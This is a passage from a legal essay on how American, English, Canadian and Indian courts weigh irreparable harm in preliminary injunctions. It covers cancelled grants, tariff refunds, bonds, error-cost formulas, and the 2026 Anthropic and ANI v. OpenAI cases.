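Other courts have resisted this view. The Second Circuit, in a 2005 case about New York's cigarette laws, said that ordinary compliance costs are typically not enough. Nearly every regulation costs someone money, so if every unrecoverable dollar counted, almost anyone challenging a rule could show irreparable harm. Some trial judges in Washington, D.C. therefore also require the loss to be serious for the business.

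That requirement makes the size of the loss part of the definition of irreparable again. Without it, a $10 filing fee that the agency could never refund would also be irreparable, but a judge could accept this and still leave the rule in force, because so small a loss would have little weight in the balance of hardships.

### Cancelled grants

In 2025 the federal government made this argument on its own behalf, telling the Supreme Court that it would never get the money back if trial judges made it keep paying grants it had cancelled.

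In February 2025, the U.S. Department of Education cancelled 104 of 109 grants for training teachers. The department listed several possible reasons in each of its nearly identical letters but did not say which applied. Eight states sued, and a trial judge temporarily ordered the department to restore the grants in those states. On April 4, three days before the order would have expired, five U.S. Supreme Court justices suspended it in *Department of Education v. California*.

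The majority thought the states were trying to enforce contracts, and so had probably gone to the wrong court. It also compared the harm to each side. The states had not refuted the government's statement that it was unlikely to recover the money once the grantees had it. No grantee had promised to return the money, and the trial judge had declined to require a bond. The majority understood the states to have said that they could afford to keep the programs running, and they could then sue for the money later. If they chose to close the programs instead, they would be causing the harm themselves.

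Justice Kagan replied that the states had consistently said the opposite and that they had already cut back their training programs. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, noted, for example, that Boston's schools had dismissed several full-time employees and that California State University had ended support for 26 student teachers.

Jackson also doubted that the government's loss was irreparable. About $65 million remained in the grants, and there was no evidence that grantees had rushed to withdraw it in the 25 days since the order. They normally claimed money for expenses they had already paid, and the department could monitor each withdrawal. Federal law gave the government several ways to recover money from grantees, and she quoted a handbook on federal grants: "In the end, the Government usually gets its money." This is a strong reply to the majority, which relied on the grantees'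 failure to promise repayment, because a grantee can owe money without having promised to return it.

The second case was much larger. The National Institutes of Health, the world's biggest public funder of medical research, had cancelled thousands of grants that it thought conflicted with the new administration's policies. The plaintiffs were researchers, doctors, unions and 16 states with public universities. After a trial on part of the case, the judge found the cancellations arbitrary and restored the plaintiffs' grants. In August 2025, five justices suspended the part of the judgment that restored the grants during the appeal.

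Their order stated the rule on money more clearly than the April opinion had. Losing money is not usually irreparable, but it becomes so if the money "cannot be recouped". The Court took this from a 2010 opinion in which Justice Scalia let tobacco companies hold back more than $240 million that Louisiana's courts had ordered them to pay toward a program to help smokers quit. If the companies had won after the program spent the money, they might have had nobody to recover it from. The majority thought the government was in a similar position, because the research plaintiffs had not said they would repay the grants if they lost. The plaintiffs had also said they could not continue their projects without federal money, and the majority inferred that they could not pay it back either.

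Under the April order, the states' loss was reparable because they supposedly had enough money to carry on. In August, the government's loss was irreparable because the researchers did not have enough money to carry on. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because they concern different sides' losses, but it is hard to see what a grantee could truthfully say about its finances that would help it on both points.

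The inference about repayment also may not hold for every grantee. A small laboratory that has spent its grant on salaries may never be able to repay it, but a state university that cannot replace a large grant next month may still be able to repay it over several years. The plaintiffs included both kinds of grantee, and the order did not distinguish between them.

In her dissent in the August case, Jackson mocked the idea that the government suffers irreparable harm whenever plaintiffs do not "pinky-promise" to reimburse it. She wrote that the government had to prove harm, and that it had given no information about how much it would have to pay during the appeal. She also questioned whether paying grants it had promised to pay harmed it in any meaningful sense. But her main point was that the researchers would lose far more, and that much of their loss was not money. Studies would become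 invalid after years of work, researchers would kill their laboratory animals, and patients would lose their places in drug trials.

The justices also disagreed about whether the researchers could get their money back. Justice Barrett, whose vote decided the case, wrote that the Court of Federal Claims could award relief if the government had broken a grant agreement. Jackson answered that the claims court cannot restore a grant. It can award damages for breach of contract, but she doubted it could do so here, because the researchers were complaining about an unlawful decision rather than a broken contract. If she was right, sovereign immunity also made the researchers' loss unrecoverable. The majority did not answer that doubt in its order, although it had treated the government's own trouble recovering money as irreparable harm.

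### Tariff refunds

The government argued nearly the reverse when importers sued over the tariffs President Trump imposed in 2025 on goods from most countries under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Importers who thought the tariffs were illegal wanted protection until the courts decided. The government answered that they did not need any, because it would refund the money with interest if it lost.

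The U.S. Court of International Trade's *AGS Company Automotive Solutions v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2025) tested that answer most clearly. The trade court had already ruled that the tariffs were unlawful, and that ruling was before the Supreme Court. The customs agency was about to "liquidate" the importers' shipments, which means fixing the final duty on each one. A liquidation normally becomes final unless the importer protests to the agency. The importers feared that the agency would treat these duties as not open to protest, leaving them no way to recover the money even if the tariffs were illegal, so they asked for an injunction to stop the liquidations.

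On December 15, 2025, three judges refused to grant the importers an injunction. The government had said in several cases that it would not oppose an order reopening the shipments and refunding the duties. The judges held it to this under judicial estoppel, which prevents a party that wins by taking one position in court from later taking the opposite one. They also concluded that they had the power to order the refunds anyway. Because refunds were available, the importers faced no irreparable harm, and the judges did not need to consider anything else.

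In 2021, the same court granted an injunction to importers who feared liquidation under a different set of tariffs. In that case, the government disputed the court's power to reopen the shipments, and an appeals court had also raised doubts about it. The importers' potential loss was much the same in both cases, but the government's promise made it look reparable in the later one.

In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Washington did not accept the promise of refunds and granted a preliminary injunction to two makers of educational toys, largely because the tariffs threatened to destroy their businesses. The government had told him that there was "virtually no risk" of importers not being made whole. That may have been true of the duties themselves, but a refund a year later would be little use to a company that had already closed.

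On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the tariffs were illegal. The Court did not explain how the government should return the money, which the customs agency estimated at $166 billion (Morgan Lewis, *Reliquidation and Relief*, 2026). In March a trade court judge, Richard Eaton, ordered the agency to create a refund system for every importer, and the system opened on April 20. The agency reported in May that it had told the Treasury to pay out $20.6 billion, and by June 1 it had accepted claims worth $89.6 billion (Anderson, *As US Customs refines its tariff refund system*, 2026).

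Payments then sped up. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*, reports that importers had received more than $115 billion by August, about 69% of the total. That is fairly quick for a program that had to process millions of shipments. Some delays were mundane. A July order from the U.S. Court of International Trade (2026) mentions 9,837 refunds that were stuck because the importers had not given the agency their bank details.

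The importers who were still waiting tended to be small. Some had run into technical errors or filed the wrong paperwork, and some could not afford the lawyers that larger companies use. Others had bought goods online through a bigger company that was the official importer, so they could not claim the refund. In July the trade court let importers that had sued claim refunds even on shipments whose liquidation had become final. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the path to those refunds as unresolved for importers that had not sued.

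By then the government was arguing that only importers that had sued could get refunds. It appealed Eaton's order, relying on *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court limited judges' power to give relief to people who are not part of a lawsuit. This did not quite break the government's promise, because most of its statements in the earlier cases had offered refunds to "plaintiffs". But in December the trade court had described the promise more broadly, as covering "importers who paid IEEPA tariffs". A small importer who read that opinion could reasonably have decided that it didn't need to pay for a lawsuit.

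Those importers may still get their money. In October the trade court certified a class action for them, and on November 10 their lawyers asked for an order requiring automatic payment to all of the more than 330,000 importers. The government has until December 9 to respond. Importers who want to sue on their own have two years to do so, and Troutman Pepper Locke, another law firm, warns that the earliest deadlines could pass in February 2027.

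The trade court's prediction in December was mostly right for the people who had asked for the injunction. They gained a clear legal route to a refund within about five months of the Supreme Court's ruling. The prediction was much less reliable for everyone else. A judge who relies on a promised payment should probably find out who the promise covers and whether those people will have to hire a lawyer to collect.

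### England and Canada ask who can pay

English judges ask about the defendant's ability to pay as a separate question. In *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), Cyanamid owned a patent on an absorbable surgical stitch and was gradually building a market for it. Ethicon, which dominated the British market for surgical stitches, was about to launch a rival product. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, restored an injunction against Ethicon. Lord Diplock set out an order of questions that English judges still use:

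1. Is there a serious question to be tried?
2. If the plaintiff wins at trial, would damages be adequate, and could the defendant pay them?
3. If the defendant wins at trial, would damages from the plaintiff be adequate, and could the plaintiff pay them?
4. If there is doubt about either remedy, which course carries the lower risk of injustice?

A plaintiff who fails at the second question normally gets no injunction, "however strong the plaintiff's claim appeared to be at that stage". Diplock thought judges should avoid trying to resolve disputed evidence early, and should compare the strength of the two cases only as a last resort, when the other considerations are evenly balanced. In the United States, by contrast, a plaintiff must show likely success on the merits from the start.

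The third question depends on the undertaking in damages. This is the plaintiff's promise, normally required for an injunction before trial, to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. The promise is worth only as much as the plaintiff can pay, so the judge has to look at both sides' finances. This order of questions makes it harder for a judge to treat a monetary loss as irreparable without asking whether the defendant could pay for it, as the American judge did in the Olaplex case.

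In *RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1994), the Supreme Court of Canada defined irreparable harm as harm that cannot be measured in money or cannot be cured, "usually because one party cannot collect damages from the other". Two tobacco companies were challenging a law on cigarette packaging and wanted to postpone new rules that required larger health warnings. Redesigning the packets would be expensive, but the companies could calculate the cost. The court still accepted that the harm was irreparable, because it was unclear whether a company could recover damages from the government for an unconstitutional law.

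The companies still lost, because the judges thought the public interest in health outweighed their expense. A year later the same court struck down as unconstitutional the part of the law that required warnings without naming their source, but the companies had already paid to comply with it. This doesn't show that the 1994 decision was wrong, because the judges had accepted that the money might be gone for good and decided that the companies should bear that risk rather than smokers.

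### How security makes a loss compensable

If a party can't be relied on to pay, security can cover the risk. The plaintiff's security is an injunction bond, in an amount the judge sets under Rule 65(c). Usually a surety company issues the bond for a fee and pays if the plaintiff can't.

In the dispute over the mother's house, suppose the brother pays $5,000 a month in interest on his building loan. An eighteen-month injunction would cost him $90,000. If his sister is poor, he will probably never collect that from her, and his loss is irreparable. If she posts a $90,000 bond and he wins, the surety company pays him. *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray 2026) argues that when there is such a bond, the judge should leave this cost out of the comparison of hardships, to the extent that the brother could prove it.

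A wrongly restrained defendant can normally recover no more than the amount of the bond. If the judge set the bond at $30,000, the brother would be $60,000 short. With no bond at all, he would generally get nothing. In *Mead Johnson v. Abbott Laboratories* (2000), a dispute over advertising for infant formula, the Seventh Circuit reasoned that a judge who has to guess should guess high. If the bond is too large, the plaintiff pays a larger fee, but the defendant still has to prove every dollar of loss. A bond that is too small makes the rest of the defendant's loss irreparable. An English undertaking normally has no such limit, but unless the judge also demands security, the defendant can collect only what the plaintiff is able to pay.

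Judges often ignore the bond requirement, which Bray describes as "often honored in the breach", though that description doesn't show how often they waive it. They frequently set a token bond, or none, when a public-interest group or a grantee sues the government, and one judge set a $100 bond in a case brought by the AI company Anthropic. Judges have a decent reason to keep these bonds low, because an environmental group could almost never sue if it had to guarantee the full cost of delaying a dam.

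But waiving the bond also leaves the defendant's loss unsecured, and the defendant can then argue that the loss is irreparable. That happened in the education case, where the majority cited the missing bond as one reason to think the government would not recover its money. A month earlier, the White House had told government lawyers to request bonds routinely in suits against federal agencies.

The defendant can offer security too. Under a no-injunction bond, the defendant stays free to act and guarantees payment if the plaintiff wins. Bray cites a 1929 radio patent case in which the defendant offered to secure any damages with a bond, and the judge held that the plaintiff had to accept this if it wanted fair treatment from a court of equity. Bray thinks a satisfactory bond could eliminate the plaintiff's irreparable harm and make an injunction unnecessary. It would work well for the furniture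 dealer, because the roofer's poverty would no longer matter if an insurer guaranteed the $80,000. The government's promise to the importers had a similar effect, although no surety company guaranteed it.

Either kind of bond pays only for losses that someone can prove in money. Abbott might be able to show how many cans of formula it failed to sell during an injunction, but it would be much harder to put a figure on the damage to its reputation with doctors. An injunction bond also protects only the people the court restrained. If the brother's demolition crew loses a month's work because of the order, the crew has no claim on the sister's bond.

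Nor would a no-injunction bond from the brother, however large, help his sister, who needs the house itself.

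## How do courts weigh irreparable harm on both sides?

An injunction can itself cause irreparable harm. Suppose a small company sells one product, a folding bicycle, and a rival claims that the bicycle infringes its patent. If a judge orders the company to stop selling the bicycle and the company wins the case two years later, it may already have lost its staff and dealers.

Judges have to choose before they know which side is right, and they try to count only the harm that a mistake would cause. If the bicycle infringes the patent, the company had no right to sell it, and its lost sales are the cost of obeying the law. Bray leaves such costs out of the comparison. Similarly, the rival's losses matter only if the company infringed a valid patent.

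### The error-cost formula

In 1978 John Leubsdorf, a law professor, argued that the judge should make whichever decision is likely to cause less irreparable harm through error. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit turned this idea into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). As Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, sets it out, the judge should grant the injunction if

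P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if she grants it. The left side is the expected harm from refusing the injunction, and the right side is the expected harm from granting it.

Suppose the rival has a 60% chance of winning and would suffer $100,000 of irreparable harm without an injunction, while the bicycle company would suffer $200,000 of irreparable harm with one. The expected harm from refusing the injunction is 0.6 × $100,000, or $60,000. The expected harm from granting it is 0.4 × $200,000, or $80,000. The judge should refuse, even though the rival will probably win. The rival would need a better than two-in-three chance of winning to justify an injunction.

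If the plaintiff posts a bond that covers $150,000 of the defendant's loss, that part of the loss is no longer irreparable. Hd falls to $50,000 and the expected cost of granting the injunction falls to $20,000, so the judge should now grant it. Any bond above $50,000 would have changed the answer.

Lichtman thinks Posner probably meant to count harm to society as well as harm to the two parties. If a judge wrongly impoverishes a company, it may give up some useful activity, which harms other people too.

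The formula doesn't fit every case. It multiplies the defendant's harm by 1 − P because a defendant who loses at trial had no right to avoid that harm. But in the sonar case, the plaintiffs could have won only a study, not limits on the training, so the harm to the Navy counted in full no matter how strong their case was. Bray makes the more general point that a judge has to predict both who will win and which final remedy she would order.

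### Can a judge supply the numbers?

The result in the bicycle case depends heavily on P, the plaintiff's chance of winning. If P were 70% instead of 60%, the comparison without a bond would be $70,000 against $60,000, and the judge should grant the injunction. Few judges could explain why they put P at 60% rather than 70%, even after studying a case for a week. Bray adds that judges tend to give too much weight to their initial view. A judge may also find it hard to abandon a prediction she has announced in public, which scholars call lock-in.

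The harms are often harder to estimate than P. According to Lichtman, most irreparable harms are irreparable only because courts cannot work out what they are worth. He gives the example of an activist whom the authorities stop from demonstrating on a particular Sunday. The activist might gladly accept enough money to hold ten demonstrations the following week, but no court could reliably calculate the right sum. If Lichtman is right, the formula needs a dollar figure for losses that judges call irreparable because they can't find one. It works best when the amount is clear and the harm is irreparable only because nobody can be made to pay.

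In a passage Bray quotes at length, the law professor Douglas Laycock argues that a single number could not represent these harms even in theory, because each one stands for a range of possible developments. The bicycle company might lose one season's sales, its best dealer, or the whole business, and each outcome has its own probability. An expected value could in principle summarize that range, but calculating it requires a probability for every outcome, and no one in the courtroom has those.

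Laycock suggests that judges use words instead of numbers, such as a strong, weak or wholly uncertain case, and severe harm, some harm or none. He still thinks the formula is helpful because it specifies how the factors relate. That seems right, since a judge who can't fill in a single number can still learn from it that a bond strengthens the case for an injunction, and that a plaintiff with a weaker case needs to show greater harm.

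### The sliding scale

Many American judges reason this way without the arithmetic. They let a strong showing on one factor make up for a weaker showing on another. Lawyers call this approach a sliding scale, and *Winter* left it unclear whether judges could still use it.

In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell*, an environmental group sought to stop logging in a burned forest in Montana. The trial judge denied the injunction in a brief order, partly because the group had not shown that it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit held that he had applied too strict a test. A plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if she shows that the balance of hardships tips sharply in her favor, that irreparable harm is likely, and that the injunction is in the public interest.

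The group's best argument was that the Forest Service had wrongly declared an emergency, which let it start logging before anyone could use its internal appeals process. Forest Service regulations allowed this if a delay would cause the government a substantial loss. The likely loss was at most $16,000, and the Forest Service had waited almost two years after the fire to declare the emergency. It had also relied on the benefit to the local economy, which the regulations did not allow it to consider. The judges found that the argument raised at least serious questions, and did not decide whether the group would probably win.

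Other appeals courts had already split over whether the sliding scale survived *Winter*. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and nearby states, had held that it did not, while the Second and Seventh Circuits had kept it. Judge Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit wrote that the more net harm an injunction can prevent, the weaker the plaintiff's claim can be, which is nearly Posner's formula in words. The Ninth Circuit also quoted William Alsup, a California trial judge, who observed that *Winter* dealt with plaintiffs who have weak evidence of injury, and dealt much less with plaintiffs whose injury is clear but whose legal case is uncertain.

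The Ninth Circuit's sliding scale therefore applies to the merits but not to the likelihood of irreparable harm. Suppose a plaintiff who is almost certain to win faces a 10% chance of an irreparable loss of $5 million, and an injunction would cost the defendant $50,000. The plaintiff's expected loss is about $500,000, so the formula clearly favors an injunction. Under *Winter*, the court may deny it because a 10% chance does not make the harm likely. The rule has a practical justification, since almost any plaintiff can describe an unlikely disaster and judges have no time to investigate them all. But it gives no weight to a small, well-documented chance of a very large loss.

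### Irreparable benefits

Lichtman himself objects that the formula counts only losses. He imagines a company with a patent on a chemical process that reduces genetic mutation in animal cells and might one day lead to a human therapy. A competitor begins research on a similar process. If a judge wrongly lets the competitor continue, the patent owner may suffer a loss that no one can value, and the competitor gains knowledge and a head start that no one can take back. Lichtman argues that this gain is a second error, because patent law is supposed to push competitors to invent something different, and they have less reason to do so if they can keep what they gain by infringing.

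A wrongful injunction can have a similar effect in the other direction. The patent owner enjoys a period without competition that it did not deserve, and other owners of doubtful patents learn that it pays to sue. Lichtman therefore adds two terms to the formula. Bd is the defendant's irreparable benefit if the judge refuses the injunction, and Bp is the plaintiff's if she grants it:

P × (Hp + Bd) > (1 − P) × (Hd + Bp)

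The new terms can change the outcome. In the bicycle case without a bond, suppose the defendant would gain and keep $80,000 from a wrongful refusal, while the plaintiff would gain and keep $20,000 from a wrongful injunction. The judge now compares 0.6 × $180,000, or $108,000, for a wrongful refusal with 0.4 × $220,000, or $88,000, for a wrongful injunction, and should grant the injunction she refused before.

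The obvious objection is double counting. If the bicycle company sells 100 bicycles that the rival would otherwise have sold, the gain and the loss come from the same 100 sales. Omri Ben-Shahar, another law professor, replied to Lichtman in a 2007 article, *Against Irreparable Benefits*. Bray cites that reply when he includes lost benefits among the plaintiff's costs, which counts a benefit without giving it a separate term. But that covers only benefits the plaintiff loses, and Lichtman is mainly concerned with benefits the defendant gains.

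Another objection is that a gain is good for somebody, so it is odd to count it as part of the harm from a mistaken ruling. If the competitor's research leads to a treatment, patients are better off, whoever owned the patent. Lichtman's answer depends on incentives. It is strongest in areas such as patent law, where the law deliberately denies some people a benefit to influence what others do. It is much weaker when the case is unlikely to change anyone else's behavior. If the brother wrongly gets to live in his mother's house for eighteen months, most of the harm is his sister's loss of the house for that time.

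Lichtman concludes that judges should acknowledge irreparable effects of every kind but concentrate on the merits, which he thinks they are best suited to evaluate. Judge Mosman took nearly the opposite view in the Montana case, where he thought that predicting the winner on a hurried schedule could seem "almost inimical to good judging." They may be thinking of different kinds of cases. A dispute over the meaning of a statute may be almost as clear in the first week as it will ever be, while a patent dispute may depend on evidence that no one has collected yet.

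### Keeping the court's options open

In a 2023 essay, Eric Brooks rejects the formula altogether. He argues that legislators weigh the competing harms when they write a law, so a judge who weighs them again before trial is replacing the law with her own policy views. After a trial about who owns a farm, no judge would give it to the losing side just because that side was more attached to it. Brooks asks why a judge's sympathy should decide who gets the farm for the two years before the trial.

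The usual reason given for weighing harms is that the merits are uncertain before trial. Brooks replies that they are often uncertain after trial too, and judges then make their best guess about the law. He also thinks it makes no sense to multiply a legal probability by the size of a harm. He compares this to a doctor multiplying a patient's waist measurement by his body mass index to diagnose obesity. Both measurements are relevant, but their product has no clear meaning.

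That comparison is unfair to the formula. If the aim is to reduce the harm that people suffer in violation of their rights, it makes sense to multiply the size of a harm by the chance that it violates someone's rights. Brooks has a better argument when he questions whether that should be the aim. He cites a case in which the Comanche Nation asked a federal judge to block another tribe's casino. The dispute was about a treaty and some regulations. The judge said only that the legal questions deserved more thought, then blocked the casino largely because of the risk of crime and the threat to the Comanches' authority over the land. Nothing suggests that the risk of crime would have affected the final ruling.

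According to Brooks, the only real difference before trial is that the judge will get to decide again. She should therefore consider option value, the value of keeping a choice open until she knows more. His main example is a prisoner who asks a judge to postpone his execution so that he can develop a new constitutional argument. The judge thinks there is a 60% chance that in a year she will find the execution lawful and a 40% chance that she will not. If she went only by her best guess, she would let the execution go ahead, which would obviously be a mistake.

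Brooks asks how much of each choice's effect over the next ten years would be impossible to reverse by the time of the final decision. If the judge postpones the execution for one year, the government spends $200,000 on keeping the man in prison, a tenth of what it would spend over the decade. A tenth of the risk that he escapes has also passed. Whether he will be executed is still undecided. Brooks estimates that postponement makes 5% of the overall effects irreversible, a figure he admits is arbitrary, while execution makes 100% of them irreversible.

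The judge then multiplies each share by the chance that the choice turns out to be wrong. Allowing the execution scores 0.4 × 100%, or 40%. Postponing it scores 0.6 × 5%, or 3%. She should therefore postpone it, and she can decide this without saying whether capital punishment is good or bad.

When both choices are equally irreversible, those shares cancel out, and Brooks would have the judge simply decide the merits. One example is a protest planned for next week, because either ruling will be final in practice. But his test is weak in such cases because it ignores how much greater one side's harm may be. Suppose a patient will die unless her insurer pays $40,000 for an operation this week, and she could never repay the money. Both outcomes are irreversible. If the judge thinks there is a 49% chance that her policy covers the operation, the judge should refuse the injunction under Brooks's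 test but make the insurer pay under Posner's formula, because a life is worth far more than $40,000.

Brooks's test assumes that a mistake against the patient and a mistake against the insurer are equally bad. He could answer that insurance law already considers how sick people are when it decides who wins. That is true of the final judgment, but it doesn't justify the assumption. The judge also has to decide how much weight each effect deserves when she estimates the share that is locked in, which brings back some of the value judgments Brooks wanted to remove.

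Bray also thinks preliminary injunctions should mainly keep options open, but he still weighs harm and gives the merits a smaller role. He would have the judge consider three things.

If the judge does nothing, a final remedy may become impossible. She has to identify that remedy and estimate how valuable it is and how likely she is to need it. In the dispute over the mother's house, the remedy is an order to hand the house over. She weighs its possible loss against the irreparable harm an injunction would do to the defendant, the court and anyone else. The merits affect both sides of this comparison, because they change the chance that each harm will turn out to be unjustified. Beyond that, Bray would use the merits mainly to filter out cases that raise no serious legal question.

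The third consideration, learning, is missing from Posner's formula. A judge can change or end a preliminary injunction as she finds out more, but Bray thinks judges usually decide once and then leave the order running until judgment. He would have them set time limits more often and ask the parties to name events that would justify another look. The judge in the house case might stop the demolition for sixty days so that an expert can examine the signature on the deed. If the signature is genuine, the brother will have lost two months instead of eighteen.

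Judges can also learn from what happens outside the courtroom. When a company challenges a new regulation, Bray suggests that the judge protect only that company, so that everyone can see how the rule works for the others. This is sensible when the rule's effects build up gradually and can be stopped. It doesn't help when doing the disputed act even once would cause the irreparable loss. For example, a judge shouldn't let a house be demolished to find out how much the sister would miss it. In such a case, the judge has to learn what she can before the act, and she needs an injunction to give her time.

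### Two rulings on Anthropic

Two federal courts weighed similar harms in the spring of 2026 and reached opposite results. Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

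Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Rita Lin, a trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, heard the challenge to one designation and the two announcements. She granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The challenge to the other designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit. On April 8, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges there refused to suspend that designation while they considered the case.

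| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation, the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's order to military contractors | The designation only |
| Harm to Anthropic | Violated constitutional rights, damaged reputation and lost business, possibly worth billions of dollars in 2026 | Mainly lost money, in an uncertain amount |
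| Harm to the government | None that the judge thought the injunction would cause | Continued dealings with an unwanted supplier during a military conflict |
| Interim ruling | Injunction granted | Stay refused, case speeded up |

Both courts accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover from the government. Lin had evidence that three deals worth more than $180 million had collapsed near completion. The government suggested that Anthropic could sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Lin replied that Anthropic was challenging government policies, not enforcing a contract, and that such a claim would not entitle it to damages.

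The government also told Lin that it had no present intention of enforcing Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, and conceded that no statute authorized the ban. But it would not agree to an order preventing enforcement, so she treated the danger as immediate, and the government lost. In the tariff case, by contrast, the government had avoided an injunction by making a promise that the court could hold it to.

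The courts treated the constitutional claims differently. Lin followed Ninth Circuit decisions that count the loss of constitutional rights as irreparable in itself. The D.C. Circuit looked for a practical effect, and because Anthropic had not shown that it was speaking less freely during the case, the judges considered the harm from retaliation to be financial. They also questioned the size of that harm, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and there was some evidence that the dispute had attracted new ones.

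The courts differed mainly in how they weighed the harm to the government. Lin's injunction did not require the military to use Claude, and everyone in her case agreed that the department could stop using it. She therefore gave no weight to the government's fear that Anthropic might sabotage a military system. The D.C. Circuit thought that suspending the designation would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of "critical AI services". It did not explain why the department could not have just stopped buying from Anthropic. Its point is stronger for the department's contractors, which could have kept using Claude in military work if the designation had been suspended.

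The D.C. Circuit also declined to predict who would win. Leaving P out of the formula is safe only if the formula favors the same side at every plausible value of P. For it to favor the government, the government's harm had to be larger than Anthropic's if Anthropic had an even chance of winning, and more than four times as large if Anthropic had an 80% chance. The judges called the legal questions novel and difficult, which suggests they did not think either side was sure to win. They described Anthropic's harm as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company and seem to have thought the military's harm was much greater.

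Each court later ruled for the side it had favored in the spring. On August 27 Lin held that the measures were unlawful, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Henderson dissented because she did not think the statute covered a supplier that enforces its restrictions openly. Lin's ruling was still in effect then, and both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes.

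Lin's early prediction matched her own final decision. The prediction may have been accurate, but lock-in would produce the same match, and we can't tell which it was from one case. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may not be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on November 20 that the court would probably grant the request.

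### Harm to the public: *ANI v. OpenAI*

Sometimes most of the people an injunction would hurt are not parties to the suit. Indian judges normally ask whether the plaintiff has a plausible case, which side would suffer more from the wrong interim decision, and whether the plaintiff would suffer irreparable injury. In July 2026, however, the Delhi High Court cited irreparable injury to the public when it refused to restrain OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a copyright suit by the Indian news agency ANI.

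Posner's formula accounts for harm to third parties only if Hd, the term for the defendant's harm, also includes theirs, as Lichtman thinks Posner intended. A bond from ANI would not help ChatGPT's users, just as the sister's bond would not help the demolition crew.

How much an injunction would harm the public depends on what it forbids. An order to shut down a service would affect all of its users, while an order to stop using one agency's articles might hardly affect them. Bray makes this point about injunctions in general: the harm to both sides changes with the scope of the order. A judge who finds that a broad injunction would harm the public should ask whether a narrower one would protect the plaintiff well enough.

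ANI may have difficulty showing irreparable harm because a news agency sells its work. Lichtman notes that American judges have become less willing to call a patent owner's harm irreparable if it has already licensed the patent to others, because the license fees give the court a price to start from. The same reasoning would apply to news articles with paying subscribers. It would be weaker if ANI could show that readers were turning to a chatbot for its reporting and that its subscribers were leaving as a result, because a license fee from OpenAI might not make up for losing those customers.

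## Does the irreparable harm requirement decide cases?

American judges routinely write that a plaintiff must show irreparable harm to get an injunction, but the requirement may not change who gets one. Laycock (1990) argued in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* that it almost never does. Laycock's (1991) book of the same title drew on more than 1,400 cases and reached the same conclusion.

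Laycock compared what courts did with what they wrote. He chose hundreds of the cases at random, which guards against picking only those that suit an argument. When a court refused an injunction, he asked whether the adequacy of damages really explained the refusal.

A judge who refuses an injunction on the ground that damages are adequate may have another reason. Suppose a builder puts a wall four inches over a boundary, and the neighbor asks for an order to tear it down. The judge refuses and writes that damages are adequate, even though courts treat land as unique and the same judge would call damages for losing it inadequate in most other disputes. The likelier reason is that moving the wall would cost $200,000 and the strip of land is worth $500. Or suppose a politician wants to stop a newspaper from printing an allegation. The judge may write that the politician can sue for libel afterwards,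 although nobody can measure the value of a lost reputation. The better explanation is that American courts hardly ever ban speech in advance.

Laycock found reasons like these behind nearly all the refusals. Some orders would have caused the defendant far more hardship than they spared the plaintiff. Others would have been hard to supervise, or would have interfered with free speech or another court's work. The adequacy of damages explained very little, because judges call damages adequate only if the plaintiff can use the money to replace what was lost. This is mostly possible with ordinary goods, such as wheat, and a baker whose supplier fails to deliver wheat rarely wants an injunction because it is quicker to buy from someone else.

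This is persuasive as an account of judges' opinions, but it is weaker evidence about disputes in general. If lawyers believe in the rule, they will tell clients with compensable losses not to seek an injunction, and those clients will never appear in a survey of cases. When an opinion gives two reasons, someone also has to judge which one decided the case, and a reader who already suspects that the rule is dead can usually find another reason in the facts.

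### Why orders before trial are different

Laycock's claim is about final judgments, and he accepts that the requirement matters more before trial. After a trial, the court knows that the defendant is in the wrong. If it then refuses an injunction, it lets a proven wrongdoer continue as long as he pays damages, and judges seldom see a reason to do that. Before trial, the defendant has not had a full hearing and may have done nothing wrong, so the judge has a good reason to make the plaintiff wait unless waiting will cause her harm that the final judgment can't repair.

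The cases described earlier fit this exception. Jeanne Murray, the gas pipelines and the US Airways pilots all lost at least partly because they could recover their money later, and all wanted relief before a final decision. In the tariff case, the judges refused the importers an injunction on this ground alone, so the requirement very likely made a difference to them.

### *eBay* and the new equity

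In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court gave the requirement new prominence at the final stage of a case. MercExchange owned a patent on a way of running an online marketplace, and a jury found that eBay had infringed it. The trial judge refused a permanent injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license the patent and did not use the invention itself. The appeals court for patent cases reversed, applying its general rule that a patent owner who wins gets an injunction unless circumstances are exceptional.

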